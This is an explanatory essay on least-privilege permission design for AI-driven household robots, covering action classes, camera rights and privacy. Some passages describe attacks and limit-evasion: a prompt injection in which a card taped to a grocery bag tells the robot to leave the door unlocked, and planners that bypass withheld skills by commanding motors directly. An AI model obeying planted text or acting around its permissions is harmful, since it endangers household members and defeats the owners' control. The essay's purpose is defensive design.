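# Least-privilege permission design for physically capable AI assistants

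## What least privilege means for an AI system that can act in the physical world

Least privilege is a computer security rule that each part of a system should hold only the rights its current job needs. A backup program, for example, gets the right to read files and copy them to another disk, but not to install software. Engineers have applied the rule to operating systems and office networks for about half a century. AI assistants that can act physically are a new and rather awkward case. Such an assistant, meaning the whole system from the software that takes a request to the machine that carries it out, may steer a robot arm, unlock a door or buy things. Any right it holds but doesn't need gives it one more way to do harm, either through its own mistake or because somebody has misled it.

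The standard wording comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), in which Saltzer and Schroeder asked that every program and every user work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They were writing about information on shared computers. In their airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings but cannot print the passenger list, while a boarding agent can print it for the flights they handle. Saltzer and Schroeder mainly expected the rule to limit the damage from accidents and errors rather than prevent them. It also shortens the inquiry after a privilege is misused, since fewer programs could have misused it.

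### An example household

In an invented household, two adults live with a 16-year-old and an 8-year-old, and a babysitter comes on some evenings. The family owns a mobile robot with an arm and cameras. The assistant that runs the robot can also work the front-door lock and place orders through the family's shopping account. Its one standing errand is to take in each grocery delivery, compare it with the order, and reorder what is missing for up to $30.

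To bring in a grocery delivery, the robot must see the doorstep, open the front door, carry bags to the kitchen, read the order and spend a little money. It doesn't need to enter a bedroom, open the door at midnight or change the delivery address. An assistant that logs in with an adult's passwords gets most of these unneeded permissions anyway.

In computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder define a *principal* as the entity that receives authorizations, and so the unit of accountability. In practice, it is a person, organisation or program whose identity the system can check. The 16-year-old has a personal login and is therefore a principal. The babysitter is a *bystander*, someone the assistant affects but who has no account on it, and becomes a principal when an adult sets one up. A *permission* is one particular form of access, such as reading a file or writing to it. For the front door,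 finding out whether it is locked and unlocking it are separate permissions.

A *confused deputy* is a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Suppose a household assistant may spend money from the shopping account but the family's 8-year-old may not. If the child says the delivery came without the chocolate and the assistant orders some, the child has, without hacking anything, used the assistant's rights to spend the adults' money.

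*Prompt injection* is text, speech or an image in the assistant's surroundings that its language model mistakes for an instruction. For example, somebody could tape a card to a grocery bag saying that a second bag is on its way and the door should stay unlocked. But a useful robot has to act on some of the text it reads, such as a "keep frozen" label. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about software agents, and suggests distinguishing harmful input from useful input by where it came from and how far it changes the task. By that test, the robot can use the label to choose which bag to unpack first, but the label should not affect whether it locks the door.

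### Three companion rules

Saltzer and Schroeder listed least privilege among eight design principles, and three of the others matter a good deal for a household robot. They offered all eight as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one should be reviewed again.

*Deny by default*, also called fail-safe defaults, means that the assistant may do nothing until a rule permits it. This makes mistakes in the rules easier to notice. If the adults in a household forget to permit the pantry, the robot stops in front of it and somebody complains that evening. If the system instead permits everything that isn't explicitly forbidden, and the adults forget to forbid the medicine cabinet, the mistake may go unnoticed for months.

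The second rule is to *check every access*, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. Suppose an adult lets the babysitter open the front door until 11 p.m. If the lock checks that permission at 6 p.m. and keeps reusing the result, it will still open for the babysitter at midnight. The rule also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which is hard when the request is a voice from the next room.

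To *separate duties* is to require two keys instead of one, as bank safe-deposit boxes do. Different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. In the household, the assistant might be able to fill a shopping basket, but if it comes to more than $30, only an adult's phone can pay for it.

### From a request to a moving arm

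Granting permissions to "the robot" as a whole is too coarse, because a current assistant consists of several programs. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) describes the usual layers. A planner, which is a language or vision-language model, turns a request in ordinary language into proposed actions. It calls skills, such as grasping an object or walking to a place. The skills pass targets to a motor controller, which corrects the motion roughly 50 to 1,000 times a second to keep the body stable and within its limits. The planner is far slower, and one built on a leading general model may need several seconds to tens of seconds for each decision. Connected devices are outside this chain, because the planner can reach a lock or a shop by sending a software command, without moving an arm.

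In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and Caltech built a clear example of an AI system that can act in the physical world. OpenAI's general model Astra directs a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, by choosing among skills for navigating, picking things up, putting them down and opening drawers. The robot first explores a kitchen it has never seen, and the model builds a virtual copy of the room from the robot's recordings. In one demonstration, the user asks for some forgotten medicine, which is out of view. The system finds the right drawer in its stored images, fetches the medicine and hands it over, then throws out a spoiled carton. The errand called for one drawer and one carton, but the model chooses the targets for the drawer, grasping and placing skills, and nothing in the drawer skill itself marks any drawer as private.

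Other systems divide the work similarly. In *EmbodiedBrain* (2026), the model only marks a destination on an overhead map. A route planner turns the mark into a collision-checked path, and a controller sends velocity commands to the G1. In *ATLAS* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 directs the same type of robot. Vision-language processing runs on an external computer, and body control runs on the robot. Least privilege applies to each of these programs separately. For example, the route planner needs a map but not access to the shopping account.

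A planner can sometimes bypass a limit set at one layer by acting through another. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes systems whose planner can skip the skills and send targets straight to the motor controller, or write a new program while running. Withholding the drawer skill from such a planner does not stop it from opening the drawer. Pyo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, simulated a smart home with 84 device models in which a robot can press an appliance's buttons or send it a software command, with the same result. Several of the planners they tested chose between the two based on whether they could read the control panel. If the adults in the example withdraw the software command for the front door, the arm can still turn the latch, so a useful limit has to name the effect (the door open) as well as the route.

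### How well these machines work

Performance depends heavily on how narrow the test is. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, which collects results up to October 2026, reports that a general model with the right software around it succeeds more than 90% of the time on some narrow simulated suites. On broader suites, the best model completed 19.0% of RobotWorld, which has 84 tasks in five domains, and 23.2% of RoboQuest, which is set in simulated kitchens. Leading models were also slow on one real arm, taking about 30 minutes for tasks that a person finishes in 20 seconds.

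Pyo and colleagues' household tasks were harder still. Two robot policies trained on human demonstrations completed none of the 120 test episodes, with or without a planner and software commands. Clumsiness explains only part of that failure, because the best planner still completed only 57.3% of its plan on average when a perfect simulated body replaced the robot's own.

Failure rates like these are a reason to take permissions seriously now, since limiting the damage from error was Saltzer and Schroeder's first reason for the rule. In Pyo and colleagues' tests, access to software commands raised the share of appliance operations that succeeded from under 2% to about 14%, while performance at picking things up and opening doors stayed as poor as before. An assistant that cannot reliably lift a bag of flour may well unlock the front door on its first attempt. For now, access to the lock and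 the shopping account is probably more dangerous in the example household than control of the arm.

Makers of home robots use *remote operators* to make up for the robots' limited autonomy. A remote operator is a person elsewhere, often an employee of the maker, who can see through the robot's cameras or move it. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, says that NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. According to Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, 1X expected to bring NEO to American homes in late 2026, with human operators steering it at first. According to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*, company representatives may see camera and sensor data from inside the home, subject to controls on when the operator can act and what the operator can do.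 Under least privilege, the operator is another principal whose permissions should be kept to a minimum.

### Why a planner is harder to limit than a program

Least privilege is well suited to phone apps. A developer writes an Android app for a fixed purpose and picks its permissions from a list, and anyone can analyse the code to check whether the app needs them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent built on a language model leaves nothing comparable to analyse. The agent receives requests in ordinary language, and the model in effect writes a new program for each one.

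One example is a browser agent that has to comment on one numbered issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Once the task is known, the minimum permissions are easy to state. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write there. Wiping its memory before working out new permissions would be secure, but the agent would lose track of its work. If it keeps the memory, the system has to work out the new permissions while that memory may contain text planted by an outsider.

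The grocery errand has the same difficulty, because which cupboards the robot must open depends on what the shop sent. If the eggs are missing, it needs the shopping account, and if the freezer is full, it has to move something or ask. Ordinary requests also tend to take more skills than they seem to. Pyo and colleagues asked people what they would have a capable home robot do, and kept 1,443 requests from 108 of them. If the robot worked every appliance by hand, 96% of the requests would take more than one skill and about 60% would take at least four. Software commands alone could complete only 39.6%. The participants were imagining a robot, so the figures describe what people want from one and not how they use it, but they give an idea of how many separate permissions a single request can require.

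The person instructing the assistant is seldom a security expert, and a parent leaving the house will not write an access policy for the freezer. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that users will make errors if they must translate what they want protected into a radically different specification language.

The planner has at least some grasp of what the parent meant, but there is a strong argument for enforcing limits outside it, in a component that applies them whatever the planner outputs. Christodorescu and colleagues object that a model that correctly denies improper access 99% of the time leaves an attacker the remaining 1%, and attackers can search for it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that in a set of tests called RoboHarm, six leading models refused 72% of requests that came as text, but refused in only 18% of trials when they controlled a real robot. Enforcing limits outside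 the planner still leaves open where they should lie, and either a model, again, or the parent has to turn "take in the shopping" into a short list of rights.

### What a body adds

Programmers can restore an earlier version of their code if an agent damages it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* observes that the physical world has no general counterpart to restoring a snapshot, and concludes that safety measures must act before the action and below the model. In the example household, the assistant can probably cancel a duplicate order for milk, but it cannot undo dropping a jar, and relocking the door does not remove anyone who has already walked in. The assistant must also check carefully what happened, because a command that times out may still have run, and repeating it may perform the action twice.

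Revoking a right also becomes a physical problem. Saltzer and Schroeder worried about an owner who revokes access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off may be badly disruptive. If an adult revokes the robot's right to carry things while it is holding a glass jar, the robot should keep just enough authority to put the jar down. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* accordingly treats a cancellation as complete only when the motion has ended, and has the software confirm that the body is in a suitable holding state before starting any conflicting action.

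Slow planning adds to the risk because the scene changes while the planner works. In RT-Safe, a simulation of robots on city streets, researchers compared a world that paused while the model deliberated with one that kept running. On the hardest routes, collisions rose about twelvefold when the world kept running, and the share of trips completed both successfully and safely fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. Permissions can also become outdated during planning. For example, a robot might be allowed to enter a hall because it was empty when the planner checked, but an 8-year-old could be standing there twenty seconds later.

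A physically capable assistant also affects people who never agreed to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder defined privacy as a person's ability to decide whether, when and to whom personal information is released, then set it aside to concentrate on mechanisms. Those mechanisms govern the users and programs of a computer system. A delivery driver is neither, but the robot films the driver, opens a door in front of them and swings an arm within their reach. The same applies to a 16-year-old's friends who visit after school and to a babysitter on their first evening. If a remote operator is helping with a task, an employee of the robot's maker sees these people too.

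## Dividing access rights by kind of action

A household that wants to limit its assistant must first decide what a single right covers. The simplest choice is one right per device, so the assistant either may or may not use the front-door lock. The alternative is one right per *action class*, a group of actions that share an access right. The right to unlock the front door then does not include the right to erase the lock's record of who came in.

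Home devices have mostly offered only coarse access controls. *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla et al., 2018) describes products on sale at the time. The Nest thermostat gave each additional user either full control or none, and the August door lock had only two access levels, guest and owner. Apple's HomeKit went somewhat further, separating viewing from control and local control from remote control. The researchers then asked people what they would choose instead, and the answers are the main evidence for dividing rights by action.

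### What people want from a shared device

Weijia He and colleagues began with a small study of 31 people, who described the good and bad consequences of device functions and sorted 24 kinds of relationship by how much access each deserved. The researchers used the results to pick 22 *capabilities*, meaning particular actions on particular devices, such as seeing which lights are on or ordering something through a voice assistant. They also picked six relationships: a spouse, a 16-year-old, an 8-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour. In the main survey, 425 adults in the United States each considered one capability and said whether each of the six people should be able to use it always, sometimes or never. Anyone who answered "sometimes" had to explain when.

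The voice assistant shows most clearly why one access right per device is too coarse. Averaged over the six relationships, 32.5% of participants answered "never" for playing music and 59.7% for ordering things online. If parents can only switch the whole voice assistant on or off for an 8-year-old, they must either block music or allow shopping. The gap was even wider for the door. Leaving out the 8-year-old, whom the researchers assumed to have no phone, 25.6% answered "never" for answering the door and 76.8% for deleting the lock's activity log. Even for spouses, only 68.4% answered "always" for deleting the log, compared with 93.5% across all capabilities.

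The person asking mattered about as much as the action. On average, 18.1% of respondents would always allow access for visiting relatives, compared with 10.3% for babysitters, 8.3% for the 8-year-old and 0.7% for neighbours. For online orders, 73.7% would sometimes let the 16-year-old buy things, while 94.7% would never let the 8-year-old. Closeness to the family didn't fully determine access. For example, 57.1% would never show a visiting relative live video from the home's cameras, but only 33.3% would never show it to a babysitter, whose job is to look after the child.

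Participants also judged whether each of eight circumstances should affect access: the time of day, where the user is, the user's age, who else is at home, what the action costs, the state of the device, where the device is and how the user has recently used it. Age mattered most, to 78.1% on average, and recent use mattered to 51.7%. The state of the device mattered least, at 23.7%. Some circumstances were important only for certain actions. For live video, 81% cared where the camera was, and for playing music, 68.4% cared about the time of day. Who else was at home mattered to 43.6%. Some of them would allow more when they were home themselves, because they could supervise, while others would allow less, because the user could ask them. A rule that is stricter when the owner is away therefore won't suit everyone.

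People worried about both wrongful permissions and wrongful refusals. Among those who would never let the 8-year-old order online, 79% called a wrongful permission a "major inconvenience". Among those who would always let someone see whether the door was locked, 63.9% of responses gave a wrongful refusal the same rating, largely because people feared a faulty system would lock them out. "Major inconvenience" was the highest rating on the scale, so these answers do not separate nuisances from serious harms such as burglary.

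From the answers that most people shared, He and colleagues proposed a set of defaults:

- Anyone at home may adjust the lights, and nobody may delete log files.
- Spouses may do everything else, and only they may buy things or change administrative settings without conditions.
- Young children may use nothing unsupervised.
- Visitors may use devices only while they are in the house, and may not use locks, doors or cameras. Babysitters may adjust only the lighting and temperature.

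The last rule is stricter than the answers it is based on, since 66.7% of participants would sometimes let a babysitter answer the door. It makes sense only as a default that a parent can relax for the evening.

The study has clear limits. It recruited paid online workers, who described what they would want in imagined situations, sometimes with devices they had never used. The 425 participants were spread over 22 capabilities, so about 19 answered for each, and the 94.7% who would never let an 8-year-old shop are 18 people. The list of capabilities includes only one machine that moves around, a lawn mower.

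The study's biggest limitation here is that it asked only which people may use a device, not what an AI may do unasked. Many participants gave their spouse full access because they believed partners in a marriage should be equal, which is no reason to give a robot full access. The answers still apply when the assistant acts at someone's request. If the 8-year-old in the example household may not order chocolate, the assistant should not order it on the child's behalf. The answers are much less useful for deciding what the robot may do when it notices on its own that the eggs are missing.

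### Existing ways of classing an assistant's actions

Phones provide the most familiar list of action classes, with separate permissions for the camera, the microphone and so on. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) adapted this model to MCP servers, the add-on programs that connect AI agents to files, websites and devices. They collected 16 uses of AI agents from the research literature, matched each with Android permissions, compared the result with Apple's permissions for desktop computers, and merged or dropped entries. They then added rights that desktop programs need whatever their use, such as managing other programs and reading the clipboard, for a total of 18. These rights cover files, commands and settings on the computer; network and Bluetooth connections; the camera, microphone, speaker and screen; and a few others, such as location.

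None of the 18 access rights covers moving, gripping or opening anything. Robots were among the 16 uses, but Bühler and colleagues matched them with Bluetooth, location, camera, audio recording and internet access. Those rights cover how a program reaches a robot and what the robot senses, but not what its arm does. A program that steers an arm over the home network would need only the right to make outgoing connections. The household could narrow that right to the robot's address, but the address is the same whether the arm is lifting a carrot or a knife. The developers who reviewed the list confirmed that it covered everything their servers needed, which is good evidence that it works for software tools but little evidence that it works for robots.

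Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, attach labels to actions instead of listing them. Their framework, SEAgent, is a form of *mandatory access control*, in which central rules bind every agent and no agent can waive them. Each tool an agent can use carries five labels:

- *Action*: whether the tool reads, writes or executes, where executing means doing something with an observable effect, such as sending a message.
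- *Object*: whether it works on the local computer, an external service or a physical device.
- *Sensitivity*: low, moderate or high. High covers irreversible harm, financial loss and danger to the user.
- *Privacy*: whether the result it returns contains personal data.
- *Integrity*: whether that result could contain malicious content, such as planted instructions.

Labels let one rule cover tools created after the rule. For example, SEAgent can bar an unverified agent from triggering any tool above low sensitivity, directly or through another agent. With rules like this, SEAgent stopped every attack in two sets of software tests.

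The labels are less convincing for physical actions. Ji and colleagues list the labels for 80 tools, and unlocking an August door lock gets the same five as granting a guest access to it, even though the guest can then come back later. Scheduling a device action through Google Home also gets those five. For a tool that sends an indoor robot to a room, human annotators chose moderate sensitivity and a language model chose high. Either could be right, depending on the room, but the label is attached to the tool, so it has to be the same for the kitchen and the bedroom. SEAgent's rules can also check details such as the room, though its designers mostly avoid relying on them because an attacker may have influenced them. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule matches, which is the opposite of deny by default and seems a poor choice for an assistant that can act physically.

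*ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) divides robot permissions into four kinds. An embodied capability module, or ECM, is a separately published robot skill, such as grasping an object or handing it to someone. Each module comes with a contract that lists what it needs, including its permissions. *Physical* permissions set the zones the robot may enter, how close it may come to people and how much force it may use. *Data* permissions cover sensor streams, maps and user data, and *network* permissions cover cloud services and other external connections. *Operational* permissions cover irreversible actions, high-force operations and safety-critical manoeuvres. In one of the paper's examples, a handover skill has to work within half a metre of a person, but the robot's current policy allows it only to drive along corridors. Checking the contract reveals this conflict before the robot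 attempts a handover.

Of these three schemes, only this one has rights for movement and force, which makes it the best starting point for a household robot. However, its physical permissions specify zones, distances and forces but not objects, so a grasping skill with a suitable force limit could pick up anything in its zone. The permission categories are also the less tested part of the work. Qin and colleagues call them forward-looking because the robot bug records they examined contained no failures of this kind.

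### Distinctions that matter for a robot

The survey answers and the gaps in these schemes suggest four questions to ask about any action. These questions add to the limits on zones and force, which still apply to all movement.

It helps to give observation and movement separate rights. Parents may want a 16-year-old to be able to see that the door is locked without being able to open it. A robot has to move in order to look, so an errand such as checking the refrigerator for eggs, which means opening it, should require both rights. Some robot software already separates actions in a way that would support this. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) lists separate tools on the Astribot S1 robot for approaching a place, picking up an object, putting it down and retrieving stored images, and a system could attach a different right to each. Observing isn't always less intrusive than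 acting, since most people would probably rather have a robot move a chair in their living room than film their bedroom.

Access rules should treat irreversible harm separately from financial loss and danger. SEAgent puts all three under the same high label, so its rules cannot distinguish them on the basis of that label. Deleting a lock's log costs nothing and injures nobody, yet it was the capability people refused most often in He and colleagues' survey. One reason to refuse is that a household would use the log to discover the other kinds of misuse. A reversible action can also become irreversible. An adult can cancel a grocery order until the shop packs it, and after that the same action belongs in a stricter class.

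**Does the effect stay inside the home?** An order, a message and a video stream to a remote operator all leave the home, and the household cannot control what happens to them next. SEAgent's object label captures this poorly because it classes both unlocking the front door and switching on a lamp as physical, although only unlocking the door can let in a stranger. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asks separately whether each tool affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world. That question is too broad for a robot, since everything it does with its arm affects the physical world. A more useful test is whether an action crosses the home's boundary through the front door, the shopping account or the internet connection.

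Access rights can distinguish actions that happen once from standing rules. He et al. compare a babysitter who unlocks the door from inside the house with one who sets a rule to unlock it whenever anybody rings the bell. The rule is far more dangerous because it keeps working when nobody is watching, and for visitors nobody had in mind. The grocery errand in the example household is also a standing rule, which is a good reason for its $30 limit.

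Applied to the example household, the four questions separate actions that a right per device would lump together:

| Action | Observes or acts | Can the household undo it? | Where the effect goes | Once or standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether the front door is locked | Observes | Nothing to undo | Inside | Once |
| Send live kitchen video to a remote operator | Observes | No | Beyond the home | Once, if the session has an end |
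| Move a jar from the counter to the pantry | Acts | Usually | Inside | Once |
| Unlock the front door for one delivery | Acts | The lock, but not an entry | Beyond the home | Once |
| Unlock the front door whenever the bell rings | Acts | The rule, but not past entries | Beyond the home | Standing |
| Reorder missing eggs after each delivery | Acts | Until the shop packs them | Beyond the home | Standing |
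| Delete the lock's log | Acts | No | Inside | Once |

### Hard cases

An action the robot can reverse may still have irreversible consequences. Suppose the robot clears the kitchen counter and puts a bottle of tablets on a low shelf. Before the robot puts the bottle back, the 8-year-old may have opened it, or an adult may have failed to find it and missed a dose. The action still looks harmless by the four questions, because the robot acted once, inside the home, and can return the bottle in a minute.

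The right to carry things therefore also needs a *scope*, meaning limits on which objects it covers and where the robot may put them. On the Astribot S1, the picking-up tool takes the object's name as an input, so a check outside the planner could in principle refuse anything labelled as medicine. That check would fail if the robot's vision system mistook the tablets for a bottle of vitamins or a spice jar. A safer rule would let the robot carry only approved kinds of object and require it to leave anything it cannot identify where it is.

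One of the adults asks the robot to bring their phone from the kitchen to the bedroom while the phone is on a video call. The robot needs only the rights to carry an object and enter a room. It records nothing itself, and the phone's owner has granted the camera permission. But the robot has still brought a live camera into a bedroom, and if the 16-year-old is on the other end of the call, they can now see a room they had no right to film.

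A phone-style list doesn't cover this because its camera right governs the program that opens the camera, not whoever moves the camera. SEAgent's privacy label wouldn't cover it either, since the label depends on what a tool returns. In their instructions for labelling tools, Ji and colleagues give the example of a tool that turns on a camera, which is labelled "general" because it returns only a report that the camera is on. A tool that carries a phone would likewise report only that the phone has arrived. The robot often can't tell whether a phone is recording, so the practical answer is probably to treat carrying any phone, tablet or camera into a room as observing that room. This will sometimes stop the robot from delivering a phone that is switched off, which seems acceptable.

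**Switching off an alarm.** Silencing a smoke alarm after the toast burns can do more harm than turning off a lamp, although the two rank the same by the four questions. Both are acts inside the home that anybody can reverse. But the alarm protects against later events, so the harm from switching it off appears only if there is a fire, and by then it's too late to switch it back on. Deleting a log is similar, because it also removes something the household relies on to notice trouble.

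Actions that weaken a safeguard or a record should therefore form their own class, whatever their other properties. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) comes close to this by ranking home actions from ordinary queries, through lights, cameras and door locks, up to high-risk alerts, with stronger confirmation towards the top. Duration also matters. Silencing the alarm for ten minutes is a single action with an end, whereas switching it off until further notice works like a standing rule. An assistant could reasonably have the right to tell the adults that the alarm is sounding and what its camera shows, but no right to silence the alarm. As with the front door, the limit has to cover the assistant's arm as well as the software command.

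### How fine the division should be

Each new class of action brings the rules closer to what people want but gives them more to manage. The survey by He and colleagues covers 22 capabilities and six relationships, which makes 132 decisions for one household, even without rules that vary by time of day. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal software agents, has just two classes. Tools that work only within the agent's own system run freely, and anything that reaches outside it requires the user's consent each time by default. This is easy to understand, but nearly everything useful that a robot does reaches outside its own software. A robot putting away a grocery delivery would have to ask for consent at the door, and again for each bag and each cupboard.

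Asking users to approve more actions does not necessarily give them more control. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) observes that fine-grained permissions are still uncommon in agents, and warns that people tire of approving requests and tend to grant too much. Yan tested having people set a few rules in advance instead. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four classes of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

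People who set rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, while those who judged every action separately blocked about 60%. The main reason was that the rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. The rules did reduce the average number of approval requests from 18 to about 11. The study compared whole designs, so it cannot show that the four classes themselves caused the weaker protection. Part of the rule-setting group also joined later without random assignment, and none of the actions involved a robot. Still, choosing "ask" makes sense when a class is broad. "Spending money" covered both the airport ride that the user wanted and a lounge pass that nobody had requested, so neither "allow" nor "never" was right for the whole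 class.

That suggests grouping actions by consequences that people would judge alike, rather than by technical operation. Yan also had people label 120 software tools by what they do, then compared several automatic ways of producing the same labels. Sorting tools into the broad read, write and administrator levels that many online services use matched the human labels exactly for only 16.7% of tools. A language model that read each tool's description matched 72.5%, but it was still not reliable enough to act as a security boundary. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked. Each extra class adds another distinction that automatic labeling can get wrong.

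Defaults can spare owners much of the work of setting permissions. For a new system, He and colleagues suggest a short questionnaire with common answers already filled in. Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, propose predicting each user's choices and presenting them in batches for approval. Prediction would save effort, but users could easily grant a right without noticing when they approve a batch, so the method seems best suited to actions the household can undo.

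A sensible compromise is to show people a small number of classes and keep the finer limits on objects, rooms and amounts underneath. For the example household, eight might be enough:

1. looking around shared rooms
2. carrying ordinary objects
3. carrying medicines, sharp objects and anything with a camera
4. opening cupboards and appliances
5. opening the front door once
6. spending money up to a limit
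7. sending images or messages out of the home
8. changing a safeguard, a record or a standing rule

The adults could leave the first two classes on permanently and never grant the eighth. This list is a proposal based on the evidence above, and people who live with a robot might divide the actions differently. Their answers to its requests would show where the divisions should change. If the adults approve every request in one class, they can safely merge it with a neighbouring class or let the robot act without asking. If they let the robot open the pantry but not a desk drawer, the class for cupboards is too broad and should be split.

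## Cameras, microphones and movement through rooms

The robot has to see the kitchen to put the milk away, so looking around shared rooms seems the easiest to grant of the eight action classes proposed for the example household. But the video it uses to steer around a chair could also show one adult what the other is doing, or end up on the maker's servers, and an adult who agrees to the steering hasn't agreed to either of these.

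An on/off switch for the camera can't separate these uses, because a robot can do very little without sight. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* follows a robot through a request to fetch a red cup. The software records where the cup is and when the camera saw it, checks that the hand is holding it, and looks again after the robot sets it on the table. These checks are needed because a grasping skill can report success when the hand has missed. A separate event monitor watches for sudden changes, such as a person entering the workspace, and can slow or stop the robot without waiting for the planner. Covering the lens during an errand could also keep this monitor from detecting those changes.

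Switching the camera off is therefore fine for an idle robot, but a working one needs finer limits on what happens to its images.

### Six rights in place of one

The household could split the camera permission into six, following an image from the lens to the maker's training data:

| Right | A narrow grant | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing for navigation | Use images to steer and grasp during an errand, then discard them | A processor on the robot with no network connection; a shutter when the robot is idle |
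| Recognising people | Match faces against the two adults and the 16-year-old, and treat everyone else as "a person" | A separate recognition program on the robot |
| Storing | Keep pictures of a delivery until an adult settles the order, for a day at most | The storage program, through automatic deletion |
| Streaming to a household member | Show an adult the doorstep during a delivery | The streaming program, with a light or sound on the robot |
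| Sending to the maker | One 30-minute operator session in the kitchen, with people blurred | Software on the robot that filters images before they leave |
| Use in training | None, or only clips that an adult has reviewed | Mostly a contract, once the images have left |

Navigation images are safest if they never leave the robot. In *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (苏, 2026), Liu Shaoshan, who heads an embodied AI centre in Shenzhen, sets out three privacy rules for home robots. Makers should process images on the device where possible, collect only what the task needs, and back this up with hardware isolation, encryption, access controls and audits. One form of hardware isolation would be a processor that receives the camera feed and passes on only the positions of obstacles.

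Planning is harder to keep at home, because many of the strongest general models run only in the cloud. If a cloud planner needs an image of a refrigerator shelf, that image leaves the house even if nobody at the maker ever sees it. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much performance is lost by planning locally instead. It tested six models as household assistants in a simulated home. OpenAI's Astra, available only through the cloud, scored 61.9%, and Gemma 4 31B, the better of the two models that could run on the robot itself, scored 42.9%.

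HomeLoop also uses separate calls to detect objects and to identify people, and the identification call returns a name only for someone the household has enrolled. A household could allow object detection and refuse identification, but it would then lose any rule that depends on who is asking, such as the one that stops the 8-year-old from ordering chocolate. A reasonable compromise would be for the recognition program to report "adult" or "child" to the permission checker and keep names and faces from the planner.

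The HomeBody robot could fetch forgotten medicine because it had kept pictures of the drawers. But anyone allowed to search such pictures can find out what is in a drawer long after the errand, without going near it. Permission to store images therefore needs a limit on who may search them as well as a deletion date.

Live video can also be misused within the family. According to 1X's product page *NEO*, owners can pilot this humanoid from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a VR device. A parent at the office could use that to check whether a delivery has arrived, or to look in on a teenager. A warning light helps the person being watched, but it's more trustworthy if it's powered directly by the camera's power supply, because an intruder who controls the software could switch off a software-controlled light.

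A household has little technical control over images once they leave the home. A home router can block the robot's connection altogether, but it can't detect whether images in encrypted traffic have been blurred. Any blurring has to happen on the robot before the images are sent. After that, the family depends on the maker's promises about who sees the images and whether they are used for training.

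Microphones need their own permissions and their own switch, because a lens cover doesn't block sound. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) say in NEO's launch statement, *1X NEO Home Robot Order Today*, that the robot recognises when someone is addressing it and so listens only when appropriate. But its software must already be processing sound from the microphones to recognise this. The strictest technically feasible version of the promise is that the robot holds a few seconds of sound in its own memory and discards them unless it hears its name.

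### What fifteen families designed

In *It's like a pet… but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had families design such limits themselves. In July and August 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison team invited 15 households into a lab that resembled a living room. The 36 participants were aged 3 to 67, and eight households included children.

The robot was a Temi V3, which has a touchscreen and can drive around and map rooms. During the sessions, a researcher in the room steered it and controlled its responses. Experimenters who use this method often hide the operator, but these researchers told participants early on who was in control and invited them to suggest things for the robot to act out. Participants were therefore reacting to the robot's presence and the researchers' scenarios, rather than to a machine they believed was making its own decisions.

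Each household first marked on its own floor plan where a robot could go. It then worked through at least two scenarios, one about data and one about privacy between people. In one scenario, Anna dictates a reminder about a surprise party while the robot, with its long-range microphones on, rolls down the hallway to collect the bins. The family proposed features that would help, went back to the floor plan to see if they had changed their minds, and chose the designs they wanted most. Sessions took 90 minutes to two hours.

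Almost all the households wanted to limit where and when the robot could operate, and all of them wanted to decide when it collected data and what it kept. Most participants preferred to store data locally or on a server the manufacturer couldn't access. Their proposals also included:

- a "privacy mode" in which the robot keeps working but records nothing
- separate profiles, so that one resident can't read another's reminders or conversations
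- vague announcements ("you have a reminder"), with the details sent to a phone
- a "guest mode" that keeps visitors away from the family's data and stops them from assigning tasks without permission
- a record of who has looked at the robot's data, and an alert when somebody uses its camera

Software settings alone did not satisfy people. Almost every household asked for something physical, such as an off button, a lens cover or removable storage. Several participants compared the robot to their smart speakers, saying they did not really believe the speakers had stopped listening until they unplugged them. About half the households wanted the robot to show that it wasn't recording, for instance by tilting its camera toward the ceiling.

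Some of the designs require the data they are meant to protect. The robot must tell residents apart to keep one resident's messages from another, so families ended up offering faces, voices or fingerprints to get privacy. One participant added that recognising the user was pointless unless the robot also recognised "the person right next to you."

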